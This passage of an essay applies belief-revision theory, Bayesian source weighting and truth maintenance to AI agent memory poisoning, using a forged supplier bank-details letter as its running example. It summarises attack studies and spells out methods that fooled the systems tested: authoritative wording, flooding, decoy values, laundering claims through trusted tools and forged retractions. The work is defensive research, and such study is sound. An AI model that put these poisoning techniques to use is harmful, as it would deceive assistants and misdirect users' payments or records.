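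Park claims to prove five of the six basic postulates: Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Consistency and Extensionality. The sixth, Closure, is missing because a belief base isn't closed. Park also claims to prove Relevance and Core-Retainment, two postulates designed to prevent needless losses in contraction, but leaves open Superexpansion and Subexpansion, which would require something like an entrenchment ordering to prove. Park considers three ways to rank beliefs and finds none obviously right: by how recent they are (which would again favour the forger), by how many other entries depend on them, and by a language model's confidence scores.

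The system deliberately rejects Recovery, a postulate of AGM contraction under which an agent that gives up p and then adds it back regains all its original beliefs:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that rejecting Recovery is wise for a memory that may contain poison. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source says that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe that she had a son and a daughter, even though that belief came from a book they no longer trust. In Kumiho, adding a claim again restores only that claim.

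Some of Park's proofs are weaker than they look. The relevance postulate allows contraction to remove a belief only if it helps to imply the one the agent is giving up. But Kumiho removes a whole version at a time. If one version contains both "The account is A" and "The supplier is paid monthly", giving up the first also removes the second, even though the second does not help to imply the first. Park acknowledges in the proof that restoring the second belief would not restore the first, but treats their being stored together as enough to satisfy the postulate. The postulate holds if each version contains a single claim, which Park allows but does not make the default.

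Vacuity has a similar problem. Park's logic treats every stored fact as independent, so "The account is A" and "The account is B" do not contradict each other. Vacuity therefore requires the agent to keep both, but the system drops A when it moves the tag. Park acknowledges that the logic is weak by design and cannot express a rule such as "at most one active preference per topic". This weakness makes Consistency easy to prove, but the proof gives little assurance that the memory makes sense.

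The formal results also apply only after a language model has turned text into structured entries. The model might file a claim under "supplier account" and then file the same claim under "bank details" a week later. Correcting the first entry would leave the second in place.

Park claims that Kumiho satisfies seven postulates, and the system passed all 49 scenarios in an automated test of them. The scenarios included what Park calls adversarial cases, such as rapid sequences of revisions and long chains of dependent entries, but none involved planting a false claim. Because the system satisfies the Success postulate, it would accept a false claim as soon as the assistant submitted it. Park also reports 97.5% accuracy in refusing a benchmark's adversarial questions, and attributes this to a memory that "contains no fabricated information", which would not be true of a poisoned memory. The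 system's main strength against poisoning is its history, which makes a bad revision easy to reverse once someone notices it.

### Whether the theory applies to language models

Language models do not hold logically closed sets of beliefs. A model may accept two statements and fail to draw an obvious conclusion from them. It may also change its answer when a question is reworded, which conflicts with Extensionality. It is also unclear where an agent's beliefs are stored. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that they may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and the model's parameters, and considers this a new challenge for AGM.

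People do not believe all the consequences of their beliefs either. Levi answered that a belief set describes what someone is committed to believing, which may be more than they actually believe. For agents, a more practical answer is to apply the postulates to the memory store and not to the model. Ordinary software can enforce rules about which entries are current, what an email may replace and what happens to the old version, even if the model that reads the entries reasons badly. Park argues for this approach, citing a 2024 study by Wilie and colleagues which found that language models revise beliefs poorly.

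This answer works for the store, but the agent's actions depend on more than the store. *Operative Contexts*, an ICML 2026 paper, distinguishes stored memory from the information that guides an agent's behaviour. Outdated or wrong information can guide an action without the user seeing it. Similarly, in Hu and Ramachandran's experiments, the largest model could follow a stale note even when it was also given the current value. So even if software guarantees that A is the only current entry for the supplier, the assistant might still pay B because the forged letter was in its context or because a backdoor produced the account number.

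## How much weight to give a claim from an unverified source

Under a belief revision rule, the assistant accepts the forged letter's claim, rejects it or suspends judgement. Using probability theory, it can instead become slightly less sure of account A when the letter arrives, and much less sure if the supplier then confirms the change by phone. The size of each adjustment depends on how likely the report was if A is right compared with if B is right.

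### Odds and independent reports

Bayes' rule gives the probability of A after a report as

P(A | report) = P(report | A) × P(A) / P(report)

The same formula holds for B. Dividing one by the other cancels P(report) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(A | report) / P(B | report) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(report | A) / P(report | B)]

The odds on A after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

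Suppose A and B are the only possible accounts, and a source has reliability r, meaning that it names the right account with probability r. A report of A then multiplies the odds on A by r/(1 − r). At a reliability of 0.9, each report multiplies them by 9. If the assistant starts with even odds and receives four such reports, the odds on A become

9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 6,561 to 1

Now suppose the assistant gives emails a reliability of 0.55, barely better than a coin toss. Each email naming B multiplies the odds on B by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. After 43 emails A is still slightly more likely, but the 44th makes B more likely, and a forger can send 44 emails in a minute.

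The arithmetic is right, but the assistant should not multiply the ratios. Multiplying them assumes that the reports are independent once we know which account is right, so that each email has a separate chance of being wrong. That assumption fails if one forger wrote all forty-four emails, because they would all be wrong together.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), ask when the fit between the parts of a story gives us reason to believe it. In their murder case, one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The fit between these reports is impressive only if the witnesses are independent, each having observed the fact they report. It counts for little if the witnesses could have conferred, or if two of them inferred their stories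 from the jacket. The forger's letter might likewise come with a matching invoice and a follow-up from "accounts", but their agreement would be no reason to believe the letter, since one person wrote all three.

### One channel that an attacker may control

A better model treats the supplier's email as a single channel that is in one of two states. With probability 0.8 it is accurate and names the right account. With probability 0.2 an attacker controls it, and it names B whatever the truth is. The chance of receiving a string of emails that all name B is then

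- 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 if B is right, because both an accurate channel and a controlled one would send them;
- 0.2 if A is right, because only a controlled channel would.

The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, whether there is one email or a thousand. In general, if c is the probability that an attacker controls the channel and would use it to push B, the channel's reports can't multiply the odds on B by more than 1/c. The assistant that started with odds of 6,561 to 1 in favor of A still has odds of about 1,312 to 1 in favor of A.

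The ceiling survives if the honest channel sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it names the right account nine times in ten, with a fresh chance of error each time. After n emails naming B, the ratio is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ)

| Emails naming B | Ratio if the assistant treats them as independent | Ratio if one attacker may control the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 81 | 4.1 |
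| 3 | 729 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 2.4 |
| 44 | about 10⁴² | 1.04 |

After the second email, further repetition makes B less credible. An honest source that errs one time in ten would hardly ever agree with itself 44 times running, but a controlled one always does. (This depends on the errors being fresh. A supplier whose letter template contains a typing mistake will repeat it faithfully.)

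The same reasoning reduces the 6,561. If the user's four statements all came from one old invoice, they count as one report. If there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody else was using the account and wanted A, the statements can't count for more than 1,000 to 1. Even with perfect evidence about March, if 2% of suppliers change banks by July, the odds on A before the letter arrives are at most 49 to 1.

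The odds on A start at 49 to 1, and the letter lowers them to 9.8 to 1. The owner then calls the supplier on a number the firm already had. If such a call gives the right answer 99 times in 100, a confirmation of B multiplies the odds on B by 99, to about 10 to 1. A denial would raise the odds on A to about 970 to 1. One independent check can therefore settle the question, which further letters could not do, however many arrived.

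The letter should also change what the assistant thinks of the channel. Before it arrives, the chance that an attacker controls the supplier's email is 20%. Afterwards it is

0.2 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2) ≈ 0.93

A surprising claim mostly lowers the assistant's trust in the source rather than changing its belief. This is sensible when the existing belief is well founded, but it can go badly wrong when the assistant's memory has been poisoned. An assistant already confident of B would treat the supplier's honest letter about A as a sign of attack.

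### How language models treat repeated reports

Language models do not reliably make this correction for copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave models news reports about invented people, so they had little else to go on. Two locally run models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted far more false claims when the number of reports rose from one to three. Telling them that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take that note into account, but the experimenters supplied it and it was true, so the result doesn't show that Gemini could have spotted the copies unaided.

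Repetition can also lead a model to favour a claim from a less credible source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about an invented person, place or thing, each with a named source, and measured how the sources affected the models' answers. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Extra training reduced the bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

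An attacker can exploit those preferences by falsely naming a preferred source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation authenticates the source. Kwon saw no such effect from a forged "system of record", but in that test the same claim without a source had already produced the highest possible error rate.

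*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that copying and independent corroboration can produce identical sets of reports, even though they call for different updates. The assistant therefore can't always tell which happened by reading the reports more carefully, and needs a record of where each one came from. The paper also proves that however many agents rewrite and discuss a fixed piece of evidence, their reports together contain no more information than the evidence did.

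Adding a reviewer may not stop agents from accepting unverified claims. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed and drew their own conclusions. They accepted more than half of the rumours, whether they used majority voting or had a judge who could see the original material review their conclusions.

### Singh's test of a Bayesian memory

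*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents Nous, a memory system that stores a probability for each value it has seen of an attribute, such as a person's employer. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each new statement.

On an ordinary test of conversational memory, Bayesian updating made no useful difference. Singh ran 385 questions from the LoCoMo benchmark with the full system, then replaced Bayes' rule with a rule that keeps the newest value. Accuracy according to a lenient model judge rose from 69.6% to 72.5%, while a strict word-overlap score fell from 36.8 to 36.3. The benchmark rarely contains contradictions between good and bad sources, so keeping the newest value is usually right. Nous also gave every statement the same reliability, so Bayes' rule could not give good sources more weight than bad ones.

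Singh then had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. The model gave confident statements 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. In 60 invented scenarios with changing and sometimes false claims, Nous now found the current value every time in the four realistic types. Keeping the newest value scored 67%, and a language model that read all the statements in order scored 90%. In a fifth type, where the false claims were confident and the true ones hedged, Nous scored zero.

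An attacker would choose the fifth type. Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative style ("Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified"), and the model gave them a reliability of 0.96. Singh wrote both the claims and the scoring system, so this doesn't prove that the same wording would work on other products, but it does illustrate why trust can't be based on wording that an attacker controls.

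The proposed defence caps the reliability of a statement according to its channel:

r = min(provenance, content)

The cap limits trust in a claim however confidently it is worded, though hedged wording can lower trust further. Singh tested this in a simulation where four trusted reports established a belief and an attacker then sent false reports through a channel with a cap of 0.2. The table gives the share of 400 trials in which the attacker changed the belief.

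| Rule for handling reports | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the newest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the majority | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes' rule, trust from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayes' rule, trust capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh removed the cap and trusted the false reports as much as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection came from the channel label rather than from Bayes' rule alone.

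The label is also the defense's weak point. When the same false claims arrived through a trusted tool that had picked them up elsewhere, they inherited the tool's high trust, and the attack's success rate returned to 100%. It fell back to zero when the claims kept their original source's label, but Singh only simulated this and did not build the tracking it requires. Singh also assumed the channel caps were correct, and all the tests were synthetic. A small demonstration with a coding assistant reproduced the main effects.

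The cap also suppresses true claims. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel capped at 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. It fell the most in noisy scenarios, to 21%, and only to 88% where conflicts were rare.

### A report that counts against itself

Singh describes such corrections as underweighted. The published formula suggests that something stranger can happen. It gives the reported value a likelihood of r and spreads the remaining 1 − r evenly over the alternatives. With n possible values, a report of B therefore multiplies the odds on B against any one alternative by

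r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

With two values and r = 0.2, this is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so a report of B divides the odds of B relative to A by four. The 50 false reports in the flood would then multiply the odds on the true value by 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The same arithmetic applies when the weak channel states the truth. Suppose the assistant correctly believes that the account is A, at odds of 6,561 to 1, and seven emails arrive saying the same. Each email divides the odds by 4, and 4⁷ is 16,384, so the assistant ends up favouring B by about 2.5 to 1. A forger who understood the system could therefore get the firm to pay B by repeatedly insisting on A. This follows from the formula, but Singh does not report it, and a working system might have safeguards that the formula leaves out.

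The weight of a report also depends on n, the number of possible values. A report is neutral when r = 1/n, which is 0.5 for two values and 0.2 for five. With ten possible accounts, four trusted reports of A at 0.9 give odds of about 43 million to 1 on A against B, yet 22 reports of B at 0.2 would overturn them. Nous adds each new value to its list when it first sees it, so an attacker might be able to weaken the cap by mentioning a few decoy accounts beforehand. Singh says the defence holds against any number of reports at a channel trust of up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. These limits fit the two-value case, where 44 reports at 0.55 would be enough to overturn the four trusted ones.

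The trouble comes from using one number for two things. A designer who sets a trust level of 0.2 probably means "we know little about this source", but in the formula with two values it means the source is wrong four times in five. Bovens and Hartmann separate these meanings with two numbers for each source: p, the chance that it reports a claim when the claim is true, and q, the chance that it reports the claim when it is false. A report multiplies the odds on the claim by p/q. A source that answers at random has p = q, so its reports change nothing. Bovens and Hartmann point out that a known liar, with p = 0 and q = 1, is very informative because we can believe the opposite of what it reports.

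An unknown sender is neither a randomiser nor a known liar. It may be the supplier, a forger, or someone who has made a mistake. Let t be the chance that it is accurate, and suppose that otherwise it would say B regardless of the truth. Its claim then multiplies the odds on B by

1 / (1 − t)

For t = 0.1, this ratio is about 1.11, which lowers the odds from 6,561 to 1 to about 5,905 to 1. As t approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1. It never falls below 1, so repeating a true claim can't discredit it. The assistant should apply the ratio once per channel, however many messages arrive through it. A smaller fix to Singh's rule would stop r from falling below 1/n, so that sending many messages through the weakest channels could neither raise nor lower a claim's credibility.

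Neither repair lets the assistant accept a true correction that comes only through a weak channel. The assistant can't distinguish the correction from a forgery, so any rule that allowed one would allow the other. It can still treat the correction as a reason to make the phone call.

### Trust scores that come from a model's judgement

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested trust scores on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. The attack planted notes saying that one patient's records had moved to another patient's number. The defence gave each candidate memory a score between 0 and 1. The score started from a model's assessment of the memory's safety and relevance, and was adjusted after further checks, including a search for suspicious phrases. A memory needed a high enough score to be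 stored and again to be retrieved, and its score declined with age.

With GPT-4o-mini as the model, the defence rejected all 23 candidate memories, harmful or useful, and scored none above 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, each with a score of exactly 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. A second check at retrieval would have removed none of them, because it relied on the same scores.

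A perfect score is especially dangerous in a system that treats scores as reliabilities. At r = 1, the ratio r/(1 − r) is infinite, so no later correction could outweigh the entry. Such a system should cap scores well below 1.

In the same study, correct records already in memory protected the agent better than the scores did. The attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty, but 6.67% of the time when it held six earlier records, two of them about the same patient. The attack's success rate rose as the agent retrieved more records, from 6% with three to 38% with ten. These experiments used one pair of patient numbers, so the exact rates may not hold in other cases.

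Trust can also come from a source's past behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each agent that writes to a shared memory a starting trust score of 0.667, which rises with consistent writes and falls with contradictory ones. In a simulation, one agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began planting false claims. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough for the system to block its writes. This kind of scoring could limit a long campaign, but it does little against a forger who needs only one letter. A supplier who really changes banks could also lose trust, because the new details contradict the record.

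### Screening the text and ranking by source

A filter that reads only the text cannot tell a plausible falsehood from a fact. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured this on Aegis, a memory system that the author's company develops. For each of 120 questions about a user's past conversations, a model wrote three short exchanges asserting a wrong answer, such as that the user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store and contained no commands or tricks.

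Aegis screens each new memory in four stages. With its best model, the screen caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a standard test, but it refused none of the 360 false memories. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, and a false memory ranked first in the search results for every question. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter wouldn't change this, because it would already need the right answer. That argument applies to filters that check the text alone. A consistency check, like the one that stopped most direct attacks in Gao and colleagues' benchmark, can also compare the claim with existing memories.

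Aegis also ranks memories partly by source. Its score adds a weighted measure of similarity to the request, a weighted trust level and some smaller terms:

score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust + …

Ordinary conversation has a trust of 0.7 and outside content has 0. A trusted memory therefore stays ahead of an untrusted one only while the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

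With Aegis's default weights (0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity), the margin is 0.175. The false memories echoed the wording of the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, well above the margin. Accuracy with this defence was 31.7%, no better than chance variation would explain. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%.

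Karunanidhi then tested what the stronger weight does when some untrusted content is harmless or even essential.

| What arrived through untrusted channels | Accuracy without source ranking | Accuracy with the stronger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false memories and much harmless chat | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The correct answers, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

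In the last row, no memory containing the answer reached the model for any question, because the penalty on untrusted content was so large that some trusted memory always outranked it. In effect, the system was hiding untrusted claims rather than weighing them. The 70% in the middle row also makes the method look better than it is, because the ranking removed distracting chat along with the poison.

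For the firm, such a setting would hide every supplier's email from the assistant, including genuine notices. The assistant would at least tend to admit that it did not know, as it did in 96.2% of its answers in the last test. But an attacker who wanted only to disrupt the firm could achieve a lot by getting good information labelled as untrusted.

*Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result from a penalty for doubtful sources. Its score for deciding which memories to keep and share cut the success rate of injected entries from 75% to zero without reducing accuracy. The two results are compatible because this penalty also applies to text that resembles an instruction, and Karunanidhi's false memories contained no such text.

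Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many retrieved memories may come from untrusted channels, without lowering those memories' scores. The assistant would still see the letter and could weigh it against the user's statement. Nobody has tested this on Aegis. The limit would have to be low, because the attack placed three false memories among the 15 retrieved for each question, and a limit of three would have changed nothing. If even one false memory got through, the model would still have to determine how much weight to give it.

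### Doubting a memory that nobody has altered

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's own record of the evidence is accurate. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which an agent can't assume this. A coin toss decides whether a traveller goes to Shangri La through the mountains or along the sea. Travellers who come through the mountains keep their memories, while those who come by the sea have theirs replaced at the gate with false memories of a mountain journey. The traveller knows all this in advance.

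Suppose the coin sends the traveller through the mountains. On the road, the traveller is certain of this. Past the gate, the traveller still has an accurate, untouched memory of the mountains, but tampering would have produced the same memory after a journey by sea. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which means the memory gives no evidence of which route the traveller took. Arntzenius concludes that the traveller's confidence should drop from certainty to one half.

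The assistant's position is closer to a milder version, in which only a fraction t of sea travellers receive false memories. Remembering the mountains would then multiply the odds of having travelled through them by 1/t. Suppose the assistant's memory contains the entry "The user confirmed account A", and that an attacker would have planted it with probability t if the user had not confirmed the account. The entry can then multiply the odds that the user confirmed the account by at most 1/t, which is 100 if t is 0.01. Memory poisoning therefore harms even agents that nobody has attacked, because they have to discount their true records too.

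Some philosophers reject Arntzenius's conclusion. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, argues that an agent's evidence can include facts about the past that it has retained, so it does not always have to infer the past from how things seem now. Schwarz (2022) treats the case as a planning problem. A traveller on the mountain road who could choose their future beliefs, and wanted them to be accurate, would plan to stay confident that they came by the mountains.

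An assistant can weigh a claim by its source only if something in its present state indicates what that source was. If the only record is a sentence in a memory file, or a summary that left out the source, the assistant can't tell where the claim came from.

Software can help distinguish a real confirmation from a planted one. If the program that receives the user's messages writes each confirmation to a log that neither emails nor the model can alter, a planted sentence will have no matching log entry. For a confirmation that does appear in the log, t is the chance that someone has broken into the log or the user's account. That could be far smaller than the chance that someone has planted a sentence in the memory, so the assistant could give the log entry correspondingly more weight.

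## When to retract a stored claim and when to let it expire

Suppose the firm learns in August that the June letter was a forgery. A log of where each claim came from will help the firm find the entry for account B. But by then the assistant may have drawn and stored further conclusions from the letter, some of which may be true for other reasons. The firm needs to remove every claim that rested only on the letter and keep the rest.

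### Storing claims with their reasons

Programs for this task are older than the AGM theory. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (1978), Doyle described a program that keeps pieces of its own proofs and uses them to update its database of beliefs. He published a full account of this truth maintenance system in 1979.

The system stores each claim with one or more reasons. A reason has three parts, written (I, O, c), and works by the rule

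c is in if every claim in I is in and every claim in O is out

A claim is "in" if the system currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. If I and O are both empty, c is a premise, which the system accepts without further support.

Suppose the letter announced a new office as well as a new account, and the user had mentioned visiting that office in May. The table shows what happens when the firm withdraws the premise that the letter is genuine.

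| Claim | Reasons on record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is genuine | Premise | In | Out |
| The user visited the new office on Mill Road | Premise | In | In |
| The supplier's account is B | The letter | In | Out |
| The supplier has moved to Mill Road | The letter; the user's visit | In | In |
| The next payment goes to B | The supplier's account is B | In | Out |

The new address stays in memory because the visit supports it independently. The payment instruction is retracted, even though it never mentioned the letter, because nothing supports it any more.

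The list O allows for exceptions. The assistant could accept account A because the user gave it, unless the supplier has closed A. If the letter said that A was closed, the assistant stopped accepting A in June. When the firm withdraws the letter, the exception loses its support and the assistant accepts A again without anyone re-entering it.

Doyle's system also requires every belief to trace back to premises without circular reasoning. Suppose the assistant stored "B is our usual account for this supplier" because it believed B was right, then used that entry as another reason to believe B was right. Without the letter, neither claim traces back to a premise, so the system drops both. But the bank's receipt for the July transfer is a separate, true premise. If the assistant has a rule that the last account it paid must be correct, the receipt will justify believing B is right again.

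Withdrawing the letter is a contraction, so it gives the assistant no reason to believe that B is wrong. "The account is B" and "The account is not B" need separate reasons, and the assistant can believe neither. If the supplier were new and the firm had no other account for it, the assistant should have no opinion about B. Here it may still reject B, but only because it again believes that the account is A and that the supplier uses one account.

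A retraction is also a claim, and an attacker could forge one. If the assistant accepted an email that read "Please disregard what your colleague told you about our account," it might remove a true premise and everything that depends on it. The assistant should therefore require at least as much authority to withdraw a premise as to add it.

### Labelling claims with their assumptions

Doyle's system works with one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objected that this makes it very hard to compare two plausible possibilities. De Kleer's version labels each claim with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let G be the assumption that the letter is genuine, V that the user's report of the visit is accurate, and U that the user's March statement about account A still holds. The labels are then:

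- "The account is B": {G}
- "The supplier has moved to Mill Road": {G} or {V}
- "The account is A": {U}
- "Send confirmation of account B to Mill Road": {G}

The last claim depends on both the account and the address, so it follows from {G} and also from {G, V}. The system keeps only {G}, because G is sufficient without V.

To find which claims are still supported without the letter, the assistant ignores every set that contains G. The new address is still supported by {V}, but account B has no support left. This test doesn't alter the memory, so the assistant can work out what follows if the letter is genuine or forged before anyone has decided which it is. If the supplier has only one account, G and U contradict each other. The system then records {G, U} as a "nogood", a combination it must avoid, but it can still reason from either assumption alone.

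Labels can also show when records that seem to corroborate each other rely on the same source. If a payment record, a session summary and a supplier profile all took account B from the letter, each has the label {G}.

The drawback is that n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer's labels avoid listing them all by keeping only the smallest sets, but the method is still designed to find every solution and does extra work when the user wants only one.

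### Whether an agent needs to keep its reasons

Truth maintenance is the usual example of a foundations theory of belief. *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) defines a foundations theory as the view that an agent should keep track of its justifications and should not accept claims that have none. Under a coherence theory, the agent considers only how well a belief fits its other beliefs, regardless of how the belief arose. AGM's belief sets follow the coherence theory.

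The two theories can lead to different decisions about the forged letter. Under a foundations theory, the assistant gives up account B because it has lost its only justification. An agent following a coherence theory might keep account B if it changes its beliefs as little as possible, since the news of the forgery doesn't contradict account B.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a coherence theory in *Change in View* (1986). Feldman (1989) explains the argument in a review of the book. People generally can't remember their original reasons for a belief, and they shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds. A foundations theory would therefore require them to abandon most of what they believe. Harman proposed that people should give up a belief only when they come to believe their reasons for it were no good.

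Harman also relied on psychological experiments in which beliefs outlived their evidence. In one such experiment, from 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them scores unrelated to their answers, and then told them the scores were false. People given high scores still rated their own ability higher than people given low scores rated theirs. According to *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992), Harman concluded from such experiments that people don't keep track of what supports their beliefs, so they can't tell when new evidence undermines them.

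Feldman replies that someone who has lost the original justification for a belief may have acquired a new one. He no longer remembered how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him. By contrast, someone who believes it will be sunny at next Sunday's picnic is unjustified if they have no forecast and no similar record of being right. A year of payments that the supplier acknowledged might likewise support an old entry for account A, even if the original message is gone.

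In a 1990 paper that Doyle quotes, Gärdenfors objected to foundations theories mainly because he thought keeping track of sources was "intellectually extremely costly." He also argued that people seldom have to withdraw a justification anyway. That second argument is much weaker for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because an attacker can supply as many bad justifications as the agent will accept.

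Doyle answered that a useful computer system doesn't have to reason as people do. If the reasons contain no exceptions, the time to update beliefs grows at worst with the cube of the number of claims, and usually much more slowly. Exceptions can make it grow exponentially, but so can the entrenchment orderings that Gärdenfors preferred. Doyle also noted that a system can store reasons without constantly checking them. He and Michael Wellman later designed a system that used the stored reasons only when this seemed worthwhile.

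Gärdenfors hoped that an entrenchment ordering could make separate records of reasons unnecessary. Under one proposed definition, p is a reason for q if giving up p would also mean giving up q. Doyle pointed out that this fails when a claim has several independent supports. The assistant would keep the Mill Road address if it lost only the letter or only the visit, so neither would count as a reason for the address.

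*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994) later proved the two theories mathematically equivalent. The proof doesn't show which kind of record is easier to maintain. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, argue that a theory can't work unless it considers the arguments that support an agent's beliefs, as well as the beliefs themselves and the logical relations between them.

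### Reasons in a machine's memory

*Harman's hardness arguments* (Millgram, 1991) criticises the inference that if one method of revising beliefs is too hard, the other must be rational. Even if the inference works for people, its premise hardly applies to software. Storing three 16-byte references for each of 10,000 memory entries takes 480 kilobytes, less than many photographs. An agent's memory can therefore follow a foundations theory, which requires keeping track of the reasons for each belief, even though a person's can't.

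The harder task is to record the right reasons. A language model may read fifteen entries before it writes a conclusion, and nothing in its output reliably shows which ones it used. If the software lists all fifteen, withdrawing one bad entry could cast doubt on conclusions that never depended on it. If the model picks the reasons itself, it may leave out the letter, and account B will stay in memory when the firm withdraws the letter. The software could also treat the listed reasons as all necessary or as each sufficient, and the wrong choice would delete good memories or preserve bad ones.

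A model's weights contain no record of where each claim came from, so a developer who discovers that a web page in the training data was poisoned can't simply retract the claims the model learned from it.

### How language models respond to a retraction

Without a separate record of reasons, the model has to work out which conclusions still hold after a retraction. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* on ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. In the simplest task, the model was given three candidates with scores and told that one had priority. The rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if none had it, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the priority and asked again.

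The correct answer stayed the same in half the cases, because the candidate who lost priority also had the highest score, and changed in the other half. The paper adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way, one on tracking a person's location and two on logical inference. The table gives average accuracy after the retraction, when the models answered directly and when they wrote a short explanation first.

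| Task | Answer should stand, direct | Answer should stand, explained | Answer should change, direct | Answer should change, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Tracking a location (bAbI) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The candidate task gives the clearest result because every model answered it almost perfectly before the retraction. Initial accuracy on the other tasks was only 53% to 76%, so some later errors may be due to the difficulty of the problems rather than the retraction.

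High accuracy on answers that should change may not show that a model reconsidered the evidence. A model that ruled out any candidate who lost priority would get all of those cases right and all of the others wrong. Qwen3-14B came close, scoring 100% on answers that should change and 17.1% on the others. In some of the written explanations, models ruled out that candidate and compared only the remaining two. But models differed widely, which the average does not show. Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.8% on answers that should change and 91.1% on the others.

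When five of the models were told to judge from the remaining evidence, their accuracy on answers that should stand rose by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tasks. Training them on examples of the candidate task raised this accuracy by 44.5 points on that task, to at least 98.8% for every model, but by only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks. Most of what they learned may therefore have been specific to the candidate task.

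These models often gave up a conclusion that still had good support, which is the opposite of the mistake people made in the debriefing experiments. If the firm told such a model that the letter was forged, the model might discard the Mill Road address as well as account B. Larger commercial models might do better, and Park and colleagues tested conversations, not stored memories. They suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning may help by making the dependencies explicit, as Doyle's and de Kleer's systems do.

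### Learning of a mistake and learning of a change

An entry can also become false even if nobody made a mistake. In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished between revision, in which an agent learns more about a world that has stayed the same, and update, in which it learns that the world has changed.

Suppose exactly one of the supplier's two accounts, A and B, is open, but the assistant has no record of which. If the bank reports that B is open, A must be closed. If the supplier instead opens B today, A may be open or closed, because opening B doesn't affect it. The assistant can therefore draw a conclusion about A from "B is open" only in the first case.

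Katsuno and Mendelzon explain the difference through the situations that an agent considers possible. Revision keeps those in the new claim's favour that are closest to the agent's beliefs as a whole. Update takes each possible situation w separately, changes it as little as necessary to make the new claim p true, and collects the results:

K ⋄ p = the union, over every w in K, of the situations closest to w in which p is true

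In the example, w could be "A open, B closed" or "A closed, B open". After the update, the first becomes "both open" and the second doesn't change, so the assistant can tell that B is open but not whether A is.

The distinction also affects how the firm should treat its earlier payments. If the supplier says, "You have always had the wrong account for us," the firm should check those payments and ask where account A came from. If the supplier says, "We changed banks on 1 June," the earlier payments and the user's March statement may both have been correct.

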